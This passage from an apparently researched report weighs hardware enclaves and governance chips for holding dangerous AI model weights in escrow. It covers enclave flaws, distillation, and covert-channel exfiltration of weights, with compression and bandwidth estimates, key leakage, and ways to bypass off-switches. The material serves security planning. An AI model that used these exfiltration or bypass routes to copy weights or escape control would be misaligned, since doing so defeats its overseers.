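|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 2 December 2025 | 29, with a separate mitigation bit set |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

The numbers are not comparable across chip generations. A key service that set one minimum of 28 for every chip would reject all patched Zen 5 machines, while a minimum of 5 would admit unpatched older machines.

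Trust in version numbers also depends on the mechanism that installs updates. Google researchers found that AMD processors could accept malicious microcode updates. AMD released a fix that attestation reports can show, but only after a BIOS update and a restart.

Some problems also require a change of settings. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) manipulated the pointer that a protected program uses to keep track of its current task. They conclude that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity while a processor core is allowed to run two threads at once. A release authority would have to require the operator to turn that feature off, and check that the operator had done so.

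The exposure can last for months. Schlüter and Shinde reported RMPocalypse to AMD on 3 February 2025, and AMD published its bulletin 252 days later, on 13 October. Until then, a release authority had no public warning that its machines were vulnerable.

AMD issued the first fix for Fabricked 139 days before its public bulletin of 14 April 2026, but didn't list the safe version numbers until the bulletin. A key service that waited for a published reason to raise its minimum version would have kept accepting vulnerable machines until then. Always requiring the newest version would have made it safe months earlier. That policy is better for an escrow, although it will sometimes block a release while the operator installs an update that turns out to be unnecessary.

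Mior and Skyfall became public before the fixes had reached everyone. According to The Hacker News, AMD dates its firmware for Mior and its microcode for Skyfall to 12 August 2026. But AMD tells customers to get the update from server makers, and it planned to send those makers the platform firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior in December. Mior's code is also public. A release authority in this position can suspend releases on the affected chips or accept the risk. It should normally suspend them, because a delay of some weeks rarely does lasting harm and a stolen model cannot be recovered.

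Vendors' severity ratings are a poor guide to which updates are urgent. AMD scored Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10. In a list from February 2026, it scored another flaw involving the set-up of the RMP at 1.8. The scores are low partly because an attacker needs administrator privileges, which the host of an escrow already has.

The ratings can also understate the damage. AMD scored Fabricked as harming integrity but not secrecy. Microsoft wrote in its advisory on RMPocalypse, reposted by Net Services Group, that the flaw "does not expose plaintext data or secrets". But Schlüter and Shinde used the flaw to decrypt a virtual machine's memory. It lets the host alter a table, and the host can then turn on debugging and read the memory. Microsoft adds that it limits, approves and logs its administrators' access to Azure's servers, but such controls do not restrain the company that runs them.

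### Broken, or complicated and closely watched?

The record supports the harsh view that AMD is repairing individual flaws in a design that will keep producing them. The RMP is the basis of SEV-SNP's integrity, and researchers have corrupted it in several ways in little more than a year. The fix for Fabricked does not address Mior, which is a separate flaw. Critics can also argue that the cause is structural, because the hypervisor that an enclave must resist still allocates its memory, schedules it and helps set up its protections. An attacker who controls the hypervisor is therefore involved in almost every step.

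Defenders of enclaves can answer that any processor looks bad under this much scrutiny. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) counted more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed at once in November 2026. They included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software and many flaws in AMD's graphics products, yet nobody treats the graphics flaws as a reason to stop using graphics chips. The start-up flaws have firmware fixes, unlike the weakness that interposers exploit. Researchers found them before any known theft, and the host of an ordinary virtual machine has the same access without an attack.

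If researchers were running out of flaws to find, the remaining ones should become harder to exploit. There is a little evidence of this, since RMPocalypse needed only control of the hypervisor, while Mior also needed a modified BIOS and a suitable device. But the sample is tiny and much of it comes from one university, so the order of discovery may reflect what a few people chose to study. The small number of attacks on TDX in this list is equally weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

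Outsiders also have trouble examining the most important parts. Schlüter and Shinde could not confirm exactly why the barriers failed, because the PSP's operating system is closed source. AMD publishes the source code of the SEV firmware that runs on it, but the public version was for Zen 4 and almost two years old, and AMD had updated the firmware 19 times since. More openness would probably lead researchers to find more flaws at first, and make a later period with few new findings more reassuring.

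Complexity is the better explanation for the failures so far, since most of them arise where separately designed protections meet. Many customers can tolerate such flaws. For example, a bank whose cloud host exploits one can install the patch, change its passwords and limit the damage. These flaws are much more serious for an escrow, because it fails permanently if the host has a working attack at any time when the key is in memory.

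RMPocalypse shows that the absence of known flaws is weak evidence of security. AMD introduced SEV-SNP on its servers in 2021, and the flaw affected every generation up to 2025. If a release authority had opened an escrow on a fully updated machine in 2022, anyone who had privately discovered the flaw could have taken the model, three years before the flaw became public.

An escrow meant to last for years should therefore plan on its enclaves being breakable at some point. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the host operator acquires a working attack before the key service can refuse its machine. If the model runs continuously for five years, the chance that this happens is

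1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

For a single two-week release it is about 0.9%, but only if the operator cannot choose the date. An operator that already knows of a flaw, or can wait until it learns of one, will time its request to exploit it.

The release authority should therefore itself choose the time and machine for each release, and keep the key in separate shares between releases. It should also try to negotiate early warning from the chip vendors, who knew about RMPocalypse and Fabricked for months before they told the public. Old servers also need a retirement date. Once a vendor stops writing firmware for a processor, any flaw found later will go unfixed, and the version number in the processor's attestation will stay at its highest value.

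## What gets out while the enclave holds?

Even if chip vendors fixed every flaw and nobody ever broke into an enclave again, an escrow would still leak. Approved users receive the model's answers, which is the purpose of a release. The escrow also can't control copies the developer made before encrypting the model, or similar models that other developers train.

### Harm through permitted answers

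An enclave controls which program runs and who can query it, but not what people do with the results. If a release authority approves a model for finding flaws in power grid software, an approved user can leave with a list of flaws, which is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. If the model works as an agent, its outputs also include the commands it sends to other computers.

People already misuse ordinary hosted models without needing the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations, surveillance and biological misuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, military researchers used the model to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan.

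A release authority can require an attested filter inside the enclave that blocks dangerous answers. But harmless answers can also teach dangerous skills. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted one on a hazardous subject. A filter is also of little use when the dangerous skill is the reason for the release, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can write attack code needs a version that will write it.

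Logging helps the authority find misuse and refuse to renew the user's permission, but by then the answers have left the enclave. Reviewers could instead read each answer before it leaves, though this is practical only for a small release. If 20 approved users each send 1,000 queries a day for two weeks, reviewers would have 280,000 answers to read. At one minute per answer, that would take about 4,700 hours, or 58 people working full time for the two weeks.

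It is often better to release less of the model's output. To test for a dangerous skill, the enclave could run the test questions, mark the answers itself and release only the scores. This does not work for someone who wants to use the model to repair software, because they need the model's answers.

### Training another model on the answers

A large collection of answers can also transfer the skill. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate and widely used way for AI companies to make cheaper versions of their own models. Competitors can also distill a model without its developer's permission. Anthropic says three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

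The numbers have since grown. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US think tank SCSP, adds at least 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks in spring 2026, which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. A later count, in the Tom's Hardware headline, links Alibaba to 151 million training queries. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, such campaigns significantly shorten the time needed to train a frontier model and reduce the cost.

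How much ability transfers depends on what the answers contain. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a small open model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models. The table shows the small model's scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH test.

| Test | Before training | Trained on questions and final answers only | Trained on worked solutions |
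|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 3.4% | 52–55% |
| MATH | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12–16% |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the starting score was so low that the small model may partly have learned how to set out a solution rather than how to do the mathematics. On MATH, worked solutions added at most about five percentage points over final answers alone. The small model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full reasoning, but the summaries still helped. An escrow should therefore keep the escrowed model's reasoning inside the enclave unless the user needs it.

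An escrow's users are few and known, which gives it an advantage over a public service. The campaigns against Claude relied on fraudulent accounts, and the US agencies describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide who is asking. A limit on queries also helps. The 280,000 answers in the example above are about 1% of what Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, but they are almost twice the 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek. Copying one narrow skill may also take far fewer examples than copying a general assistant.

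The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That may suit a commercial service, but in an escrow it could mislead a legitimate tester. It also doesn't stop an approved user from later selling or losing the answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct querying.

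### A gate for sensitive information

A model is easier to copy when users see more than its finished answers. Some interfaces also return the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and debugging tools may show its internal calculations. In model extraction, someone uses such information, or very many answers, to imitate a model or reconstruct parts of it.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to control this information. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that develops internet standards, and not a standard itself. Das notes that attestation usually happens when a session begins. It establishes that the machine is in an approved state, but not that a particular piece of information may leave an hour later.

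In Das's design, the model's sensitive output stays inside the protected area until a checker has confirmed what it is, where it is going and whether the recipient has any allowance left. The checker deducts the release from the allowance, and a gate at the boundary lets the output through only if it matches the permission.

Das gives the example of a testing partner who is allowed 100 detailed probability responses. The model can compute the 101st, but the gate does not release it. The partner cannot get more by restoring an old copy of the software that shows only 20 releases, because the protected count stays at 100. If two requests arrive when one release is left, only one succeeds. Engineers also have to close or guard every other exit, including debugging tools and direct links between GPUs.

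The gate is meant to prevent an improper release, which makes it stronger than signed records of what the model did, which can only prove that one took place. An escrow could use the same mechanism with an allowance of zero for the weights and a fixed allowance for ordinary answers, so that a user could not exceed the query limit by tampering with the software.

Das states that the design cannot stop someone entitled to ordinary answers from training on them. Nor does it eliminate side channels, flaws in the gate itself, or covert channels, which hide information in permitted traffic. The design specifies no protocol or hardware, so an escrow's engineers would have to build the gate and show that nothing could bypass it.

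### Slow theft through the permitted channel

Even if the hardware works as designed, the approved program could leak the weights themselves through a covert channel, sending them out in small pieces among its answers. This could happen because the program contains a flaw that the reviewers missed, or code that someone hid in it.

A limit on outgoing data, like the one the *SL5 Standard* requires, restricts this kind of theft. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 GB by that route, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At 1 megabyte per second, copying it takes

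10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

which is less than a two-week release. At 10 kilobytes per second it takes 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years.

Compression shortens these times. A thief can compress a model further than a company would for everyday use, because the stolen copy doesn't need to run quickly and the thief can repair the damage later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before compression. The same compression would shrink a model stored at one byte per weight by a factor of about seven.

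| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 10 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1,000 GB | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 1.7 days | 166 days |
| 0.1 bits per weight | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 14.5 days |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight model kept most of its numerical accuracy at 0.1 bits per weight, but they did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. They also got much worse results with a 7-billion-weight model than with their smallest model. At about 1.5 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it had much less training to recover. Still, a release authority should not assume that 10 kilobytes per second is safe for a long release.

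An escrow with few users can set a much lower limit. If the 280,000 answers average 600 tokens (words or parts of words), they total about 360 MB, or 300 bytes per second over two weeks, using Rinberg and colleagues' count of about 17 bits per token before compression. Even the 12.5 GB version of the model would take 16 months to leave at that rate. Rinberg and colleagues also compressed chat text to about a tenth of its size with a language model tuned to the subject, so the limit could be lower still.

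Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far narrower channel. A small model attempts a problem, asks a larger one ten yes/no questions and then revises its answer, so only ten bits leave the larger model. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, this corrected 23–72% of the small model's failures on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. Much of the benefit came from the small model checking its own work. On GSM8K, for example, it corrected 19% of its failures when it answered its own questions and 23% when the larger model answered them. The larger model also had the correct answers. The results are therefore weak evidence that ten bits would be enough for legitimate users, and they warn that an adversary could use the same technique to extract more information per bit.

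In an escrow, a more basic weakness of limiting outgoing data is that the leaking program could send the short decryption key instead of the weights. A host operator who has the encrypted files needs only that key to recover the weights. The limit therefore works only if the encrypted files also stay behind it and someone other than the host enforces it.

### Copies from before the sealing

None of these precautions matters if a readable copy of the weights already exists elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can compromise a model's secrecy. Developers also regularly save checkpoints during training, which are snapshots of the weights that let them resume after a crash. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Staff may also have copied the model to other machines for testing or saved a version in a more compact number format.

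It is hard to find every copy. Suppose a 90-day training run saves a checkpoint every six hours, 360 in all. If the chance of overlooking each one is only one in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁰ = 30%

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with this. In the first, the developer secures the machines that train and finish the model, encrypts the result and immediately destroys the readable copies. This works with computers developers already use, but attestation cannot prove that no readable copy remains. Inspectors can compare storage records and watch technicians destroy disks, yet they would not know about a disk missing from the records.

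A developer could encrypt every checkpoint from the first day with keys kept in a single device, so that destroying those keys would make all the checkpoints unreadable at once. Destroying the keys would not help if someone had copied the weights from a training machine's memory, where they have to be readable.

The second way is to train the model entirely inside enclaves and encrypt it for the escrow before it leaves them. The weights are then never readable outside the enclaves, and attestations can show which software handled them at each stage. However, the protection has to hold on every machine throughout training, and today's confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between machines that large training runs need.

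As a compromise, the developer could do only the final fine-tuning in an enclave. This protects the skill that this stage adds, but not the rest of the model. A developer that kept the earlier version and the fine-tuning data could repeat the stage outside the enclave.

For the largest models, that leaves supervised destruction as the practical choice for now. It is quite useful to an honest developer that wants to bind its future management, but it gives little assurance to a rival government that suspects the developer of hiding a copy. The date of sealing also matters, because if people used the model before then, their conversations with it may still be for sale and a thief may already have the weights.

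### Similar models from other developers

An escrow holds one set of weights, and another developer may independently build a model with the same capability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most serious case because nobody can withdraw them after release.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag is somewhat longer for cyber capabilities, the skill in the power grid example. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

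The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Another closed developer might match the escrowed model before any open developer does.

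These gaps are for models that people could query. A model in escrow from the start would give competitors few answers to learn from, so its lead might last longer. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and SCSP puts the two models only five points apart on Epoch AI's index (163 and 158). But SCSP cautions that benchmarks cannot separate the effect of distillation from Chinese developers' own engineering progress, and nobody knows how much longer the lead would have been without distillation.

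Gomes argues that restrictions alone do not prevent highly capable models from appearing elsewhere, which is a fair reason to question whether locking up one model is worth the trouble. He cites DeepSeek R1, which its developer built despite severe export controls on chips. Restrictions may also push people towards unsupervised tools. In a survey that Gomes cites, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But Gomes mainly objects to restriction without a supervised alternative. An escrow that promptly approved reasonable requests would provide that alternative, while one that refused nearly everything would encourage the shift to unsupervised tools that he describes.

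A delay of several months can still be valuable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes withholding the weights of the most capable models until there is credible evidence that safeguards can manage the risks. It also calls for governments to use the time to build their capacity to monitor and respond to misuse.

The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose grid operators use the escrowed model to find flaws in their software, and fix half of the remaining ones every two months. After six months, an eighth of the flaws would remain for an attacker with a newly released open model to exploit. Six months would help much less against a biological threat if the main defence were a vaccine that took years to develop.

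To gain this benefit, the authority has to let defenders use the model and accept the risk that some answers will leak. It should also keep testing open-weight models for the skill it is trying to contain. Once one of them matches the escrowed model at that skill, attackers can download it, and the enclave mostly hinders people who would have asked for permission.

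## Would purpose-built hardware do better?

Better hardware could make the weights harder to steal, but it could not stop an approved user from misusing the answers or a competitor from building a similar model. Companies added today's enclaves to general-purpose processors. Attackers can tap or alter traffic to memory, and the processor accepts old data as current. The enclaves also depend on a large amount of software and on vendor keys that outsiders cannot audit. Researchers have proposed three kinds of hardware to replace or supplement these enclaves.

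| Weakness of today's enclaves | Secure weight module | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed memory bus | Memory inside a tamper-resistant device | Memory inside a sealed enclosure | No effect |
| No freshness | An attacker must first breach the device | An attacker must first breach the enclosure | No effect |
| Large trusted computing base | No operating system or drivers | An added chip checks everything that leaves | No effect |
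| Vendor keys that outsiders cannot audit | Needs a new way to manage keys | Open design, with updates signed by several parties | Secret keys stay with the authoriser |

### Encrypting memory better

Encrypting more of a machine's connections is not enough. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system encrypts every bus in the rack, but the memory buses that researchers attacked in 2025 also carried encrypted data. The encryption has to produce different output each time it encrypts the same data, and the chip has to detect when someone replaces current data with an older copy.

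A chip that only runs models could detect tampering with less overhead than a general-purpose processor, because the weights do not change while a model answers queries. The original SGX needed a version number for every 64 bytes, since any block might change. Data that never changes needs only a fixed tree of hashes with its root on the chip. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into AI chips in small devices, proposes such a tree as future work. If a block did not match its hash, the hardware would stop the transfer before the altered weights reached the processor.

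With a 32-byte hash for every 4 kilobytes, a terabyte of weights would need about 8 GB of hashes, compared with 125 GB for SGX-style version numbers. Keys are small enough to stay on the chip. Unlike the weights, the model's intermediate results change, so they would still need version numbers or memory that an attacker cannot reach. The *Tessera* design also excludes from its threat model attackers who measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and a host operator is well placed to do both.

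### A sealed device for the weights

For its highest security level, RAND recommends a device that stores a model's weights and cannot output them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this a secure weight module and sets out what engineers would have to develop. Its authors include staff of RAND and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs).

A purpose-built module would run the whole model inside a tamper-resistant boundary and accept only a few commands, such as one to answer a query. It would have no operating system, hypervisor, driver or general-purpose instructions. An intruder who took over the host machine could send queries but would have no command for copying the weights.

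The chip would store the weights in memory that it can write only once. Queries, intermediate results and answers would be held in a separate area, and fixed pathways between the two would prevent weights from leaking into that area. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip performed an invalid operation.

Such a device would remove most of the software that an enclave has to trust. Gekker and colleagues also expect its simplicity to make formal verification more practical. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property, such as never outputting a weight. Many of the flaws in AMD's enclaves arose where separately designed protections interacted, and a simpler device would have fewer such places.

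Protecting a whole AI accelerator is much harder than protecting the simple circuits in a hardware security module. A trillion-weight model that fills six B200 GPUs would need six modules of the same capacity. The connections between them would lie outside the tamper-resistant boundaries, so they would need encryption that also detects replayed data. Alternatively, engineers could put all six accelerators inside one larger boundary.

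The module would also have to limit what its answers reveal. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely next words, withholding the model's reasoning, adding random noise and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. They point out that hardware security modules draw on decades of research into which cryptographic operations are safe to expose, and that no equivalent research exists for AI models.

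The module alone would not solve the problem of vendor keys either, because it still has to prove that it is genuine before anyone loads a model. Gekker and colleagues say that key management, which today falls to the vendor by default, may need a different trust model.

A more radical option is to build the weights into the chip's circuits. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Taalas makes chips that each run one fixed model at about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times the speed of a GPU. Such a machine has no model files for an intruder to copy. But the manufacturer needs the unencrypted weights to make the chip, and the finished chip has no decryption key to withhold, so a release authority would have to lock up the chips themselves.

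### FlexHEG and model locking

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a supervisor to an ordinary AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it.

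If sensors detect tampering with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently. This circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

Model locking would use this hardware to encrypt a model from the start of training. As Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it, the guarantee processor would encrypt all weights before they left the chip. An oversight body would hold the decryption key needed to deploy the model elsewhere, or several parties could hold it jointly so that none could approve a deployment alone.

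Training on sealed chips would largely solve the problem of forgotten checkpoints, because any checkpoint the developer saved to disk would already be encrypted. Inspectors would no longer have to rely on the developer to find and destroy every readable copy, but they would have to make sure the developer trained the model only on sealed chips.

Model locking alone still lets the laboratory use its own model. A stricter escrow could add the operating licences that Petrie and colleagues propose, so that a device can perform certain actions only while it holds an unexpired licence. The licence could come from one authority or require signatures from a majority of a group of governments. This could prevent even the laboratory from running the finished model on the device without a valid licence.

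The weak point for an escrow is the firmware that contains these rules. The designers want several parties to sign each update, and suggest that a chip might stop working if its owner goes about three months without installing one. But signers who can change the rules can also approve firmware that exports readable weights. Petrie and colleagues think early versions probably could not restrict what future updates contain. Like other policy changes, an update should therefore need at least the quorum required for a release, and the key-holders should have time to inspect it before it takes effect.

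FlexHEG also leaves the problem of judging a user's intent unsolved, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge.

### Off-switches spread across a chip

A single guarantee processor is also a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each AI chip instead. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows:

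1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie uses an expiring allowance because an owner could shield the chip from any stop signal.

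An attacker has to disable the blocks without damaging the circuits they control, since a few faulty circuits can ruin a calculation. Suppose an attacker can bypass any one block safely 99.9% of the time, and that a single failure spoils the chip. With 10,000 blocks, the chance of success is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0045%

or about one in 22,000. The blocks in the main design also contain no secret, so there is nothing like Intel's attestation key to steal from them.

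This calculation assumes that each block fails independently. A stolen authorisation key or a flaw in the shared design would unlock all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends dividing the authorisation key among several parties and mixing different designs on one chip. In one variant that uses no cryptography, the authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 bits that the block selects at random. After about 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next licence's 50 bits. At one guess per second, 2²⁵ guesses would take about a year.

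The blocks would need little space. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 is a tight budget once engineers add protection against power measurements and deliberately induced errors. Even blocks ten times that size would use only about 5%.

Off-switches are much less useful for an escrow than one would expect from these numbers, because they control the chip, not the model. A licensed chip can run any model, and a thief with the weights can run them on a chip without an off-switch. Petrie mentions licences for particular models only as future work. The design is also meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, but a thief could run a trillion-weight model on six or eight.

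The licensing messages could create a new leak. Petrie estimates that a chip would send about 10 kilobytes of nonces and notes that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centres. A 32-byte decryption key would fit into that message more than 300 times, so an escrow that used off-switches would have to stop the software running the model from altering the nonces.

### What open designs make checkable

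A chip's root of trust is the set of parts that verify its firmware and guard its keys. In today's enclaves, much of its design is secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend building on open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for a root of trust. Outsiders could then read the circuit design, look for flaws and compile the firmware themselves. Schlüter and Shinde could not fully do this when they investigated AMD's security processor.

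Publishing a design does not rule out a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, including the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specification was public. They suggest that suspicious governments should design the hardware together and require a justification for every choice. These precautions matter most for the enclosure, because physical defences are harder to verify mathematically than circuits or software.

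The factory could also depart from the published design. Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of the finished chips. This works well against widespread tampering but is likely to miss a few altered chips, which may be all an attacker needs. Suppose a factory alters eight chips in a batch of 10,000. Inspectors who destroy 300 chips at random have only about a 22% chance of finding one of the eight, even if they recognise every alteration. If the release authority then draws eight chips at random for its own machine, the chance of getting any altered chip is about 0.6%. The authority should therefore both have a sample inspected and pick its own chips at random, without the factory knowing which ones it will use.

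A physically unclonable function could address part of the vendor-key problem. It turns tiny, uncontrolled differences between chips into a fingerprint for each one. A chip can derive its secret key from this fingerprint, so the vendor does not have to create a key, burn it in and promise to delete its copy. Someone must still record which fingerprints or public keys belong to genuine chips, and a dishonest factory could register a fake. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes a related use where a model runs correctly only on the chip whose fingerprint it matches.

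Rival governments that cannot agree on one design could each supply part of the device. In a proposal by Aarne and Petrie, all data passes through two guarantee processors, one from each side, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A hidden export function in one processor would be much less useful, because the other would not produce the same output. Each side could also build its own enclosure around the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price.

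### What exists by late 2026

The IBM 4758, on sale in 1998, could already run any program inside an enclosure that responded to tampering, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk. But such devices handle small secrets and do not have to power or cool a rack of AI accelerators.

Newer work has brought tamper protection closer to AI hardware. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), a speaker presented tests of a system that destroys a GPU when someone tampers with it, using commercially available products. In November 2026 AMD launched tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips. According to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026), a second piece of silicon covers the back of the main one, and the chip will not start if someone damages or removes the cover. These are reconfigurable chips for customers such as defence and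 finance companies, not substitutes for data-centre GPUs.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported that work had begun on a partial flexHEG prototype, made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit. The AI processor accounted for most of that cost, and the prototype was not meant to satisfy all of the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG or embedded off-switch designs, or tested them against physical attacks.

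| Hardware | Most advanced stage reported | Time estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Secure weight module | Proposal | Several years to production (Gekker and colleagues) |
| FlexHEG | Demonstration from standard parts under way | 18 months to 4 years of development (Ansari) |
| Model locking | Proposal | 1–5 years (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
| Embedded off-switches | Circuit design on paper | 18 months to 4 years of development (Ansari) |

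Ansari rates 20 kinds of hardware governance on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". FlexHEG and embedded off-switches are on the third step, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable and cryptographic control of training by several parties as speculative. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and parts of it were out of date. Ansari repeats a 2025 statement that GPU enclaves do not support several GPUs at once, but Asad and Grunseid ran eight together in 2026.

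The time estimates are not independent either. Ansari takes an estimate of 18 months to 4 years from a 2024 study of secure chips that Aarne co-wrote, and Gekker and colleagues give the same range for tamper resistance against states. Petrie or Aarne also wrote most of the detailed designs. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Lead times and cost for an escrow

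Most estimates concern governing a large share of the world's AI chips, which is a harder task than escrow. Ansari adds four years for wide deployment, for a total of roughly six to eight years or more. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that built-in hardware would take 1–4 years to reach all leading chip designs and a further 2.7–3.9 years to displace older chips, or 3.7–7.9 years in total. They had hoped for deployment by 2027.

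An escrow that only has to run one finished model could start with a few dozen devices, so it would not have to wait for older chips to disappear. But a small order gives a chip company little reason to design a new product. Retrofitting existing accelerators is therefore more promising. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card with one that acts as the guarantee processor, which a company other than the chipmaker might be able to build. An attacker can separate retrofitted parts from the chip more easily than built-in ones, so the machine would still need a sealed enclosure.

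Operators will also resist hardware that is expensive or unreliable. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that data centres would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss for the secure weight module. A release authority could accept higher costs for one dangerous model with few users. It would be less tolerant of false alarms, since a faulty sensor could erase the only working copy of the key. The key-holders should therefore keep their shares after loading the model.

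In the meantime, an escrow could use the improvised protection that Petrie and colleagues expect in early systems: locks, seals, cameras, and sensors that trigger a memory wipe if someone opens the server. This would make it harder to install an interposer during a release, but inspectors would still have to examine the machine before sealing it.

### Untested against a state

Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to withstand every attack by a state. Specialised laboratories can open a chip and edit its circuits, but they cannot do this economically to thousands of chips. For a treaty, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, as in nuclear verification.

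That standard is too low for an escrow. A state has to open only one device that contains the model, and evidence of the break-in would come only after the weights had been stolen, so the device must destroy its keys before an attacker can read them. Gekker and colleagues say that the current American standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, was not designed with state attackers explicitly in mind, and that no commercial testing company can fully simulate such an attacker. Government specialists would therefore need to test even a finished module, and a rival government might not believe their results.

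### Who would control the switch?

Hardware that runs only with a valid licence gives power to whoever issues the licences. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist chips that can be disabled remotely, because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, could use this as leverage. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a country's reactors, so nuclear inspections, the usual comparison, offer no precedent for this power. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a significant potential for abuse. They propose requiring several major states to approve any rule, or using the hardware only to verify what chips have done.

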